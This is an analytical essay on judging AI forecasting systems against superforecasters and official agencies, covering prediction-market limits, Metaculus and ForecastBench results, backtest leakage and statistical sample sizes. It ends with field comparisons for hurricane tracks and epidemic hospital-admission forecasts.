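A prediction market can pay out only on events that people can observe. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel and refund all bets if the condition fails. The price therefore estimates how likely the outcome is in worlds where the condition comes true, for whatever reason. To settle a contract on the effect of a pause, the organisers would have to compare the world in which Congress passed one with the world in which it didn't, and they could observe only one.

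Choosing the dates carefully removes part of the problem. If the contract is on a company's share price in two years, conditional on the board firing the chief executive next month, a later fall in the price cannot have caused the firing. But Dynomight describes a case in which a billionaire buys the company, and people say that he hates the chief executive and would wreck the firm out of spite. The firing would confirm the rumour, so traders would expect a low share price after it, even if the chief executive is terrible.

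Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that traders may not bid what they believe even if the market makes the decision, so that nothing else can influence it. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. On present information, A is the better coin. But a trader who expects others to discover which kind B is before the market closes would pay almost a dollar for B, because she wins a dollar if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and she gets her money back. Dynomight also offers a proof that, where bets are refunded below some cutoff price, no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe.

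The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to govern, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias is real but avoidable. When someone ran the coin example as an actual market, traders did push B far above A, but the price corrected once the organisers revealed B's nature. Hanson says the bias arises when information arrives after prices form but before the decision is made. His remedies are to announce the decision just before making it, to let people with inside information trade, and to include waiting as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias* he adds that a body using these markets could randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, because a random decision reveals nothing about the people who made it.

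Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that a decision market that rewards honest forecasts has to give every option some chance of selection, including those that look bad. Making that chance tiny makes the payouts erratic and the worst possible loss large. They suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict some other signal, such as the decision maker's own private evidence, so that scoring doesn't depend on seeing the outcome. They have tried this only in simulations.

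Each of these remedies changes how the decision is made, which someone reading a price on a website cannot do. She should ask whether the people deciding know things that traders do not. If they do, the price may be a useful clue, but like a correlation in a medical survey, it does not show that one thing caused another.

### A treaty forecast that its reader set aside

Alexander also asked the two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres do. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His allies in AI safety had been spending money and energy to get such a treaty. He decided the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about people who would stubbornly refuse to trust them.

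He was right that no track record covers the question directly. As he reports it, the question has no deadline. To be scored, it would need one, along with a rule for how much slowing counts. Scoring would also struggle to separate the two figures, 1% and 2.2%. If the true probability were 1% every time, about 1,100 unrelated questions of this kind would have to resolve before the 1% forecast's lead was two standard errors above zero.

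His reason was that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and there is good evidence that they have. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One unlikely event proves little, but Todd found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress on many questions.

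These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, whereas a treaty depends on two governments. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a worse record on politics. Her main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which the technical claims held up but most of the political and geopolitical ones did not. Superforecasters, by contrast, have been tested heavily on what governments will do. The part of the treaty question furthest from what they have been tested on is how fast AI will advance and whether that will alarm the two governments.

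A reader can legitimately set a forecast aside when she can say how her question differs from the tested ones and which way the difference would push the forecast. She should also be willing to make the same objection to a forecast she liked, and to look for a source with a better record on such questions. If she objects only when the number is unwelcome and then returns to what she already believed, the objection is an excuse. Alexander's objection was partly legitimate, because faster progress than forecasters expect might make a treaty more likely. But that justifies only a limited increase in the figures. Multiplying the odds by five, a generous correction, turns 1% into about 5% and 2.2% into about 10%. His reason does not support going back to his earlier hopes, and probably few campaigners would have raised the issue of range if the answer had been 60%.

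Ordinary reporting pointed the same way. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement unlikely and a narrower one possible. Trump and Xi have since made two agreements, neither of which slows AI down. Four days after Campbell's article, CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit without major breakthroughs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that in November they agreed AI should not launch major strikes on its own, but neither government explained how that would work.

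Alexander could also have accepted the 1% and kept supporting the campaign. The forecast already reflects the efforts that campaigners are likely to make, but a donor needs to know how much her money would change the chance of a treaty, and neither figure measures that causal effect. If the campaign raises the chance from 0.5% to 1%, it is worth funding whenever the treaty would be worth more than 200 times the campaign's cost.

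### What an institution offers besides a probability

An official body may be worth consulting even when its forecasts are no better than an AI forecaster's, because it provides things besides forecasts. Each of these other things can also distort its forecasts.

Institutional experts can have confidential data that an AI forecaster searching the web won't find. Central banks see the books of the banks they supervise, and health agencies receive hospital reports before publishing them. Outsiders cannot easily check how much this data helps. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes its staff's forecasts only after about five years. Officials may also give secret evidence too much weight because few people have it.

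Institutions also have causal models. A health agency can run an epidemic model with and without school closures, and a central bank can compare inflation with and without a rise in interest rates. These models address policy questions that a scored forecast leaves open, though their answers depend on assumptions that nobody can check, because only one of the policies is carried out. The models also affect the institutions' own forecasts. The Bank of England's main inflation projections assume that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, so they are conditional on a policy. A bank responsible for returning inflation to target also has some reason to favour a model in which it succeeds.

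Agencies usually publish their reasoning, and legislators, courts and journalists can make officials defend it. An AI forecaster also gives reasons, but nobody has to defend them. Public questioning exposes bad arguments, but officials who expect it may choose the number that is easiest to defend, often one close to last month's or another agency's.

Many agencies have a duty to warn, whereas an AI forecaster answers only the questions people put to it, and the farmer might never have thought to ask about El Niño. But the public forgives a false alarm more readily than a disaster without a warning, so officials are tempted to overstate small risks. They would do better to lower the probability at which they issue a warning and report their estimate unchanged, since other people use it for other decisions.

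Finally, an agency can give everyone the same instruction at the same time. A town can clear its roads before a hurricane if households leave in an agreed order, but it may not manage to if each household follows its own app. People can obey an evacuation order even if they disagree with the official probability. But one instruction has to suit people in very different situations, and officials who worry about confusing the public may keep to it after their own forecast has changed.

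### When the choice of source changes the decision

A reader does not always need to know which forecast is better. Suppose that leaving home before a hurricane costs a household 2 units, in money and trouble, and that the household loses 100 if it stays and the hurricane strikes. If the chance of a strike is p, the average loss from staying is 100p, so the household should leave when p is above 2%. In general, people should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent, which forecasters call the cost-loss rule.

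If an agency gives a 5% chance of a strike and an AI forecaster gives 10%, staying loses 5 or 10 on average and leaving loses 2, so the household should leave on either forecast. If the forecasts are 1% and 5%, the household should stay on the agency's forecast and leave on the AI forecaster's. The choice of source matters only when the threshold for leaving, here 2%, lies between the two forecasts.

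Even then, one mistake may be worse than the other. If the household stays and the true chance is 5%, it loses 3 more on average than if it had left. If it leaves and the true chance is 1%, it loses only 1 more on average than if it had stayed. It should therefore leave if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that 5% is the correct figure.

The loss in this rule is only the part that acting would prevent. If the storm would destroy 20 units' worth of the house whether or not anyone was inside, leaving saves only 80 of the 100 units, and the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5%. The household therefore needs an estimate of how much loss evacuation would prevent, which a storm forecast does not include. Emergency officials are more likely to have that estimate than a system that forecasts hurricanes.

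The farmer's disagreement also shrinks when she works out the chance of a flood on her land, which is what she cares about. Suppose that chance is 40% if this El Niño breaks the record and 15% if it doesn't. The chance of a flood is then 30% under the official forecast of 60%, and 36% under an AI forecast of 85%. The gap has fallen from 25 points to 6, and it affects her decision only if insurance costs between 30% and 36% of the loss it would cover. If she is deciding how much cover to buy, she can apply the same test to each extra amount.

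## How accurate AI forecasts are, and how to read their record

When two forecasts point to different decisions, the reader needs to know how accurate each source has been. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than AI forecasters. By late 2026 the main tests no longer showed a clear difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and the best humans, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

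AI forecasters seem to have overtaken most laypeople earlier than that, which is enough for the track-record argument. When researchers launched ForecastBench, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the best models did roughly as well as the median forecast of the general public. By October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, that median had dropped to 22nd on the leaderboard. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of the people in it, so a system that beats the public's median should beat most individual readers even more easily. The comparison with superforecasters shows whether a reader would lose accuracy by using a machine instead of the best human forecasters.

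### Bots against paid professionals

Metaculus runs the most careful comparison of AI and human forecasters, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Developers enter AI bots, and ten human Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

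Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. The bot side is the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the ten that did best on the shared questions would have partly rewarded luck on those questions.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pro team gave it. If the bots say 80% and the Pros say 85%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.80/0.85), or −6, if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.20/0.15), or +29, if it doesn't. Zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%.

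| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The interval in the last row follows from this p-value.

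The first four seasons show no improvement, and the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout. Metaculus did not test the bots against Pros in autumn 2025, so the gap closed at some point between the measurements before and after that season. The gain from spring to summer 2026 is too small to be meaningful. The summer figures don't prove that the teams are equal, because the interval includes a Pro lead of six points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 66%.

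In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. As in the example of 80% and 85%, this can happen when the more confident forecaster collects many small wins and occasionally takes a large loss. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.5), though both samples were small. Some of the bots' points on numerical questions also came from the answer format rather than foresight. Bot makers noticed that when an answer had to be a whole number, they could put all their probability on whole numbers, which human entrants could not easily do because they draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them.

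Individual Pros kept an edge over individual bots for longer. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten still did in summer. Luck has more influence on a ranking of so many individuals, so Metaculus puts more weight on the team result. But a reader who pays for one AI forecast relies on one bot, and the best single bot in spring scored −4.5 against the Pro team.

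### The Metaculus Cup and the size of a sample

The Metaculus Cup gets more publicity, because anyone can enter and it ends in a ranked list of people and machines. An AI from the start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and one from Preseen came third in spring 2026. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 cup, according to Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reported that on 20 August AIs held first place and four other places in the top ten. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, and that no AI had won before.

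The ranking is less informative than it looks, because each cup has only about fifty questions. Alexander checked the summer standings partway through and found that only two of the ten people in the spring top ten were there again. Two AIs had also repeated, but one of Preseen's had fallen to 40th. De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The next cup ends on 1 January 2027.

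A large number of entrants can also make a forecaster's rank look better than it is, because most entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 in Brier score (0.101 against 0.081). If the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is 0.15/√n. For a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, √n has to be 2 × 0.15/0.02 = 15, so the comparison needs 225 questions. Over a fifty-question cup, the standard error is 0.021, about as large as the gap.

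Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so a gap of 0.01 needs 900 and a gap of 0.005 needs 3,600. Even these counts are optimistic, because with 225 questions and a true gap of 0.02, the measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The better forecaster needs about 450 questions for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. All of these figures also assume that the questions are unrelated, and ten questions that all depend on the same election may provide little more evidence than one.

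FutureSearch's bot finished 41st in the spring FutureEval tournament, even though its average score was high enough for a place in the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, and the bot had answered only 51 questions. That is too few to tell whether it is one of the best forecasters in the field or was lucky.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench can collect larger samples because it is automated. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and data series such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. All the questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in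 training, as Epoch AI points out.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi, was slightly behind them overall (p = 0.41), and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On dataset questions, AI had caught up in May, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters by July on a preliminary table covering only those questions. The Institute gives this result less weight because models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates. Market questions more often call for judgement about one-off events, and Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on them.

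The superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them, the Institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. By Dominus's calculation, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. Cassi was 0.022 better than the market on its own, later questions. The confidence intervals for the two leads overlap almost completely, at roughly 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi.

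This method assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are in 2026. The comparison understates Cassi's skill relative to the humans if traders using AI have since made prices more accurate, and overstates it if the newer questions come from thinner markets with cruder prices. Dominus checked one version of this problem, that the 2024 questions happened to have prices that were easy or hard to improve on, and found that correcting for it only changed the superforecasters' lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179. In the Institute's simulations, rankings based on the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order of forecasters, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

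Because of the adjustment, the published index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026 because the pool had become harder, though nobody had changed a forecast. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, and an AI that beats an old human score may not be the better forecaster.

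### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a human score fixed in 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work, and randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. It also thinks that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions, and it suspects that top systems rely on the market prices they are shown.

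The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The human score is the median of 39 superforecasters, which already has most of the benefit of a crowd, so the charge that the humans lacked teamwork is only partly right. A reader who commented on the Institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model.

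FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Its human forecasts are new each season, its Pros talk to one another, and both sides are teams. In its July reply, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every comparison. That was accurate at the time, but in September Metaculus published the spring result, in which the margin had shrunk to 1.25 points. The objection about the old human score is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but FutureEval, which doesn't have that flaw, has produced much the same result.

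Good Judgment's remaining objection is harder to answer. FutureEval's questions are all short-term, while the company says its clients ask long-term questions on which there is little data. It reports that AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small, and outsiders can't check the results.

The Institute promised a new superforecaster round and new types of question for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander was still citing the July comparison on 19 November, when he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

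### Forecasts replayed after the event

All of these contests count only forecasts made before the event. Developers also use backtesting, which means testing a system on questions that have already resolved and telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. With backtesting, a developer can get results in a day instead of months and can run two versions of a system on the same questions.

When a model is tested on past events, the outcome can leak into its forecast. The model may have read about the event during training, and telling it to forget does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know an outcome. The search engine may also return an article that was updated after the event or misdated.

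One system that supposedly beat the Metaculus crowd shows how fragile such a result can be. Its developers tested it on 177 past questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, against the crowd's 0.0952. Before a final statistical correction, which nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used above, it would also take about 28,000 questions to establish a lead as small as the claimed 0.0018.

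Alur and colleagues were more careful with their AIA Forecaster, and they reported a score of 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters on replayed ForecastBench questions. They found leaks in 1.65% of search results, which could be enough to explain this small lead because a system reads many results for each question. A system with a true score of 0.111 would appear to score 0.108 if it found the answers to just under 3% of the questions. They also ran a live test on 64 markets, but said this was too few to distinguish their system's accuracy from the market's.

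A good backtest is still a promising sign. Several systems that did well on questions with a strictly enforced cutoff date, including Mantic's, went on to do well in live tournaments. But a good backtest isn't enough to justify relying on a system without a live record.

### The best of hundreds, and what sellers report

A benchmark with many entrants will have a winner even if none of them forecasts well. Suppose a hundred AI systems are each exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and each is tested on 225 questions, so that the standard error of each comparison is 0.01. If their errors were unrelated, the luckiest system would appear to beat the superforecasters by about 0.025, more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in 2025. In practice AI systems make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller.

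Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who remarked that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Dominus measured this problem in August, when 527 entries had answered enough market questions to test. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they had been shown, and none was significantly more accurate after he corrected for running 527 tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters' median were significantly more accurate than the price. About 90 entries might have been as accurate as the price, and chance alone would make roughly two of those appear significantly better.

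Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without the allowance, because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests. That argument is good for the superforecasters, since the benchmark was built around them. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled out Cassi's system for topping the table, and many of the questions that put it there were also in Dominus's tests. A better check is to pick the winner on one set of questions and score it on another, as Metaculus does with its bot team.

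Companies that sell forecasts can also choose which results to publish, with no table to show what they left out. The day after the midterm elections of November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gave its forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 against 0.101 for Polymarket, a large prediction market. The calculation is open and easy to follow, but it covers only 16 races, one of them still undecided. In Iowa, the only state where the two sources favoured different candidates, superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the lead of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004. The superforecasters also gave the Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three, so a single national swing towards the party could account for most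 of the lead.

AI companies tend to talk about profits. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another said that his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, and money made from other traders is harder to fake than a backtest. But an AI can scan hundreds of markets and trade only where the price looks wrong, so its profits are better evidence that it can find other people's mistakes than that it would be accurate on the one question a reader brings to it. Founders whose AIs lost their seed money are also less likely to talk about it at conferences.

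The reader should also check that the record belongs to the system she is using. Alexander estimates that ordinary models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters built on them. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best of the 65 bots that ran an off-the-shelf model on Metaculus's simple standard prompt came 18th. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets a forecast closer to that bot's than to the winners', and probably worse than the bot's, because the bot was given fresh news and averaged five attempts.

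### Whether AI will pull far ahead

In a passage that Alexander quotes in his July essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that such events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already close to the best accuracy this randomness allows.

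The Brier score can quantify the limit on forecasting accuracy. If 30% of the events in a category happen and nothing knowable beforehand distinguishes them from the rest, no forecaster, however intelligent, can expect a score below 0.21. Chess has no such limit, which is why machines could surpass people by so much.

They disagree with people who expect more from AI about how much of the best human forecasters' error is chance and how much comes from things the forecasters could have found out. De Neufville gives some reason to think that a substantial part comes from things they could have found out. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, and he says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He thinks AI systems have room to improve because they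 still have trouble opening some web pages. But published facts help most with questions whose answers are nearly settled, and may help much less in forecasting a decision that a head of government has not made yet.

Results up to 2026 cannot show whether AI forecasting will stop at the human level or surpass it, because AI would look level with humans now in either case. Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction that it will stop there. He suggests watching whether AI scores flatten out after reaching the top human level, and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two.

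A fair test would need live geopolitical questions and new human forecasts each season. An AI win on share prices or economic data, where AI may already be strongest, would not count against the prediction. Judging by the summer results, one FutureEval season would be enough to confirm an AI lead only if it were about 6.5 points or more. Three seasons of the same size would lower that threshold to about 3.7 points. Testing geopolitical questions alone would take longer, because they make up only part of each season.

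The hardest part of comparing AI with human forecasters might be deciding whether people who use AI still count as human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and a team of superforecasters using a current model might keep level with the AI indefinitely. Whether that would prove Narayanan and Kapoor right depends on whether such a model is a simple automated tool, which would be hard to argue. Scoring human teams both with and without AI, alongside the AI working alone, would avoid a dispute about this afterwards.

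## How official and expert forecasts compare, field by field

Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval compares AI forecasts with an agency's. The human forecasters in both are generalists, who may be asked about subjects as different as Senate votes and car sales. AI systems now match them, but a household in a hurricane's path can't tell from that whether to prefer an AI forecast to the weather service's. The weather service's forecasters have spent their careers on one kind of question and can send aircraft into the storm.

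A reader deciding between AI and expert forecasts needs a comparison from her own field, in which both sources forecast the same events equally far ahead. Superforecasters beat experts on geopolitical questions, so an AI that matches superforecasters won't necessarily beat experts on hurricanes. AI systems also differ widely. The best AI hurricane forecasts come from a neural network trained on weather records, and a chatbot won't be as accurate unless it looks up that network's forecast.

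### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center publishes scores for its own forecasts every year. During a storm, its forecasters issue a forecast every six hours, giving the storm's expected position and maximum wind at eight times up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, they reconstruct each storm's actual path and measure how far off each forecast was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2025 and scores the main computer models on the same occasions, including one from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

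The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that conventional weather models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. AI models apply relationships learned from decades of past weather and run much faster, so they can produce many slightly different forecasts of one storm. The Center scored the average of the forecasts from DeepMind's model. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

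| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Atlantic, forecasts scored | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

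In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official ones from one to three days ahead, and the two were about level at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific they were level for the first day and a half. After that, DeepMind's errors were smaller, by 27% at four days and 22% at five. Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic lead slight, which seems to understate it, because the Center's own three-day error in 2025 was only 5% below its average for the previous five years.

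The official forecast and DeepMind's are both far better than a layperson's guess. The Center measures skill against a simple formula that uses only how storms usually move and how the current storm is moving. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the formula was off by 294 nautical miles on average. The official forecast cut that error by 72%, and DeepMind's cut it by 77%.

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look larger than it is. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 21 five-day forecasts that the Center can score, and they share many errors. Three such storms could supply all 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic column. DeepMind's model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific.

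Official forecasters did as well or better on storm strength. In the Atlantic, the two sources' average errors were within 1.5 knots of each other at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official errors were 7–21% smaller throughout. The hardest storms to forecast are those whose winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Over 2023–25, the official forecasts caught more of these than the real-time models that the Center compared them with.

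DeepMind's hurricane model continued to lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and a formula that combines several models and corrects their recent biases was more accurate than both.

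People on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts should be careful with that 30%. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic for the whole season. Only Isaias became a hurricane, and it approached the Gulf coast in October, after Franklin's cutoff, so his figures include no Atlantic hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. Most of Franklin's five-day forecasts therefore probably came from the Pacific, where DeepMind already had a long-range lead in 2025. For an Atlantic storm five days away, the 2025 result is still more relevant, and it was close to a tie.

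The Center began using DeepMind's model as guidance in 2025, so its forecasts are not independent of the model's. Its forecasters could often see the model's forecast before issuing their own, but their track forecasts were still less accurate. Google DeepMind (2026) credits the Center's forecasters as collaborators on its *Nature* paper, which found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

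This looks like Raz's argument for preemption, which says that people who weigh a better source against other reasons do worse than the source itself. But before the 2025 season nobody knew which source was better. No other single model had matched the official Atlantic forecasts over 2023–25, and copying an untested model would have been reckless. By 2026 the forecasters had a year's record of the model's performance, yet the gap remained, so they may still have been giving the model too little weight.

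Lowry explains that the Center also aims to keep its forecasts steady, and knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that swings back and forth every six hours. Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, shows the drawback of an unsteady forecast. DeepMind had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a shift to the east, while the official track moved east gradually. Franklin judged that the official forecast had closed in on the right track sooner. Average error does not measure steadiness, which may matter more to a mayor than a few miles of accuracy.

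Hogsett urges the public to follow the official forecast because it is the most skillful and outperforms any individual model. The Center's own report contradicts him on track forecasts in 2025. The official forecast's steadiness and accompanying warnings are better reasons to follow it.

The two sources often agree. Hurricane Melissa, one of three category 5 storms in the Atlantic in 2025, was hard to forecast. NOAA rated DeepMind's track forecasts for it as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model. A reader who sees two different tracks on a map can use the Center's forecast cone to check whether they conflict. The Center sizes the cone to contain two-thirds of its past errors, which in the Atlantic in 2026 meant a radius of 200 nautical miles at five days. If the AI track lies well inside the cone, the official forecast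 already allows for it.

The Center also forecasts the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. It issued 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were well calibrated, but disturbances given a 10–30% chance of developing within seven days developed more often than forecast. Readers can correct for this by treating a low seven-day figure as a little higher than stated.

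### Flu and COVID-19

Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks outside groups to forecast hospital admissions for every state up to three weeks ahead, then combines their forecasts into an aggregate called an ensemble. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports 26, 27 and 30 teams in the three flu seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. Comparing an AI model with the CDC here therefore usually means comparing one model with the combined forecasts of dozens of teams.

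The CDC's projects use the weighted interval score because teams forecast ranges of possible numbers, which the Brier score does not suit. The score for each range is its width, plus a penalty if the true number falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. A team whose 80% range is 100 to 150 admissions gets 50 if the answer is 140, and 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 if the answer is 160. The final score is a weighted average over many ranges, and lower is better. Teams do best by giving ranges only as wide as their uncertainty requires.

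Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested a Google AI system on forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. A language model wrote forecasting programs, ran them, and kept rewriting the most promising ones. For each period of the 2024–25 season, the system chose the program that had forecast best over the previous six weeks. Across 52 states and territories, its average score was 26, about 10% better than the CDC ensemble's 29 (lower is better).

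But this was a backtest on data as it stood on 1 May 2025, after most of the season was over. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the AI may have worked from cleaner numbers than the teams had at the time. The language model might also have read which methods worked that season. The researchers guarded against the most obvious problem by choosing each program before the weeks it forecast, but this does not remove the other two problems.

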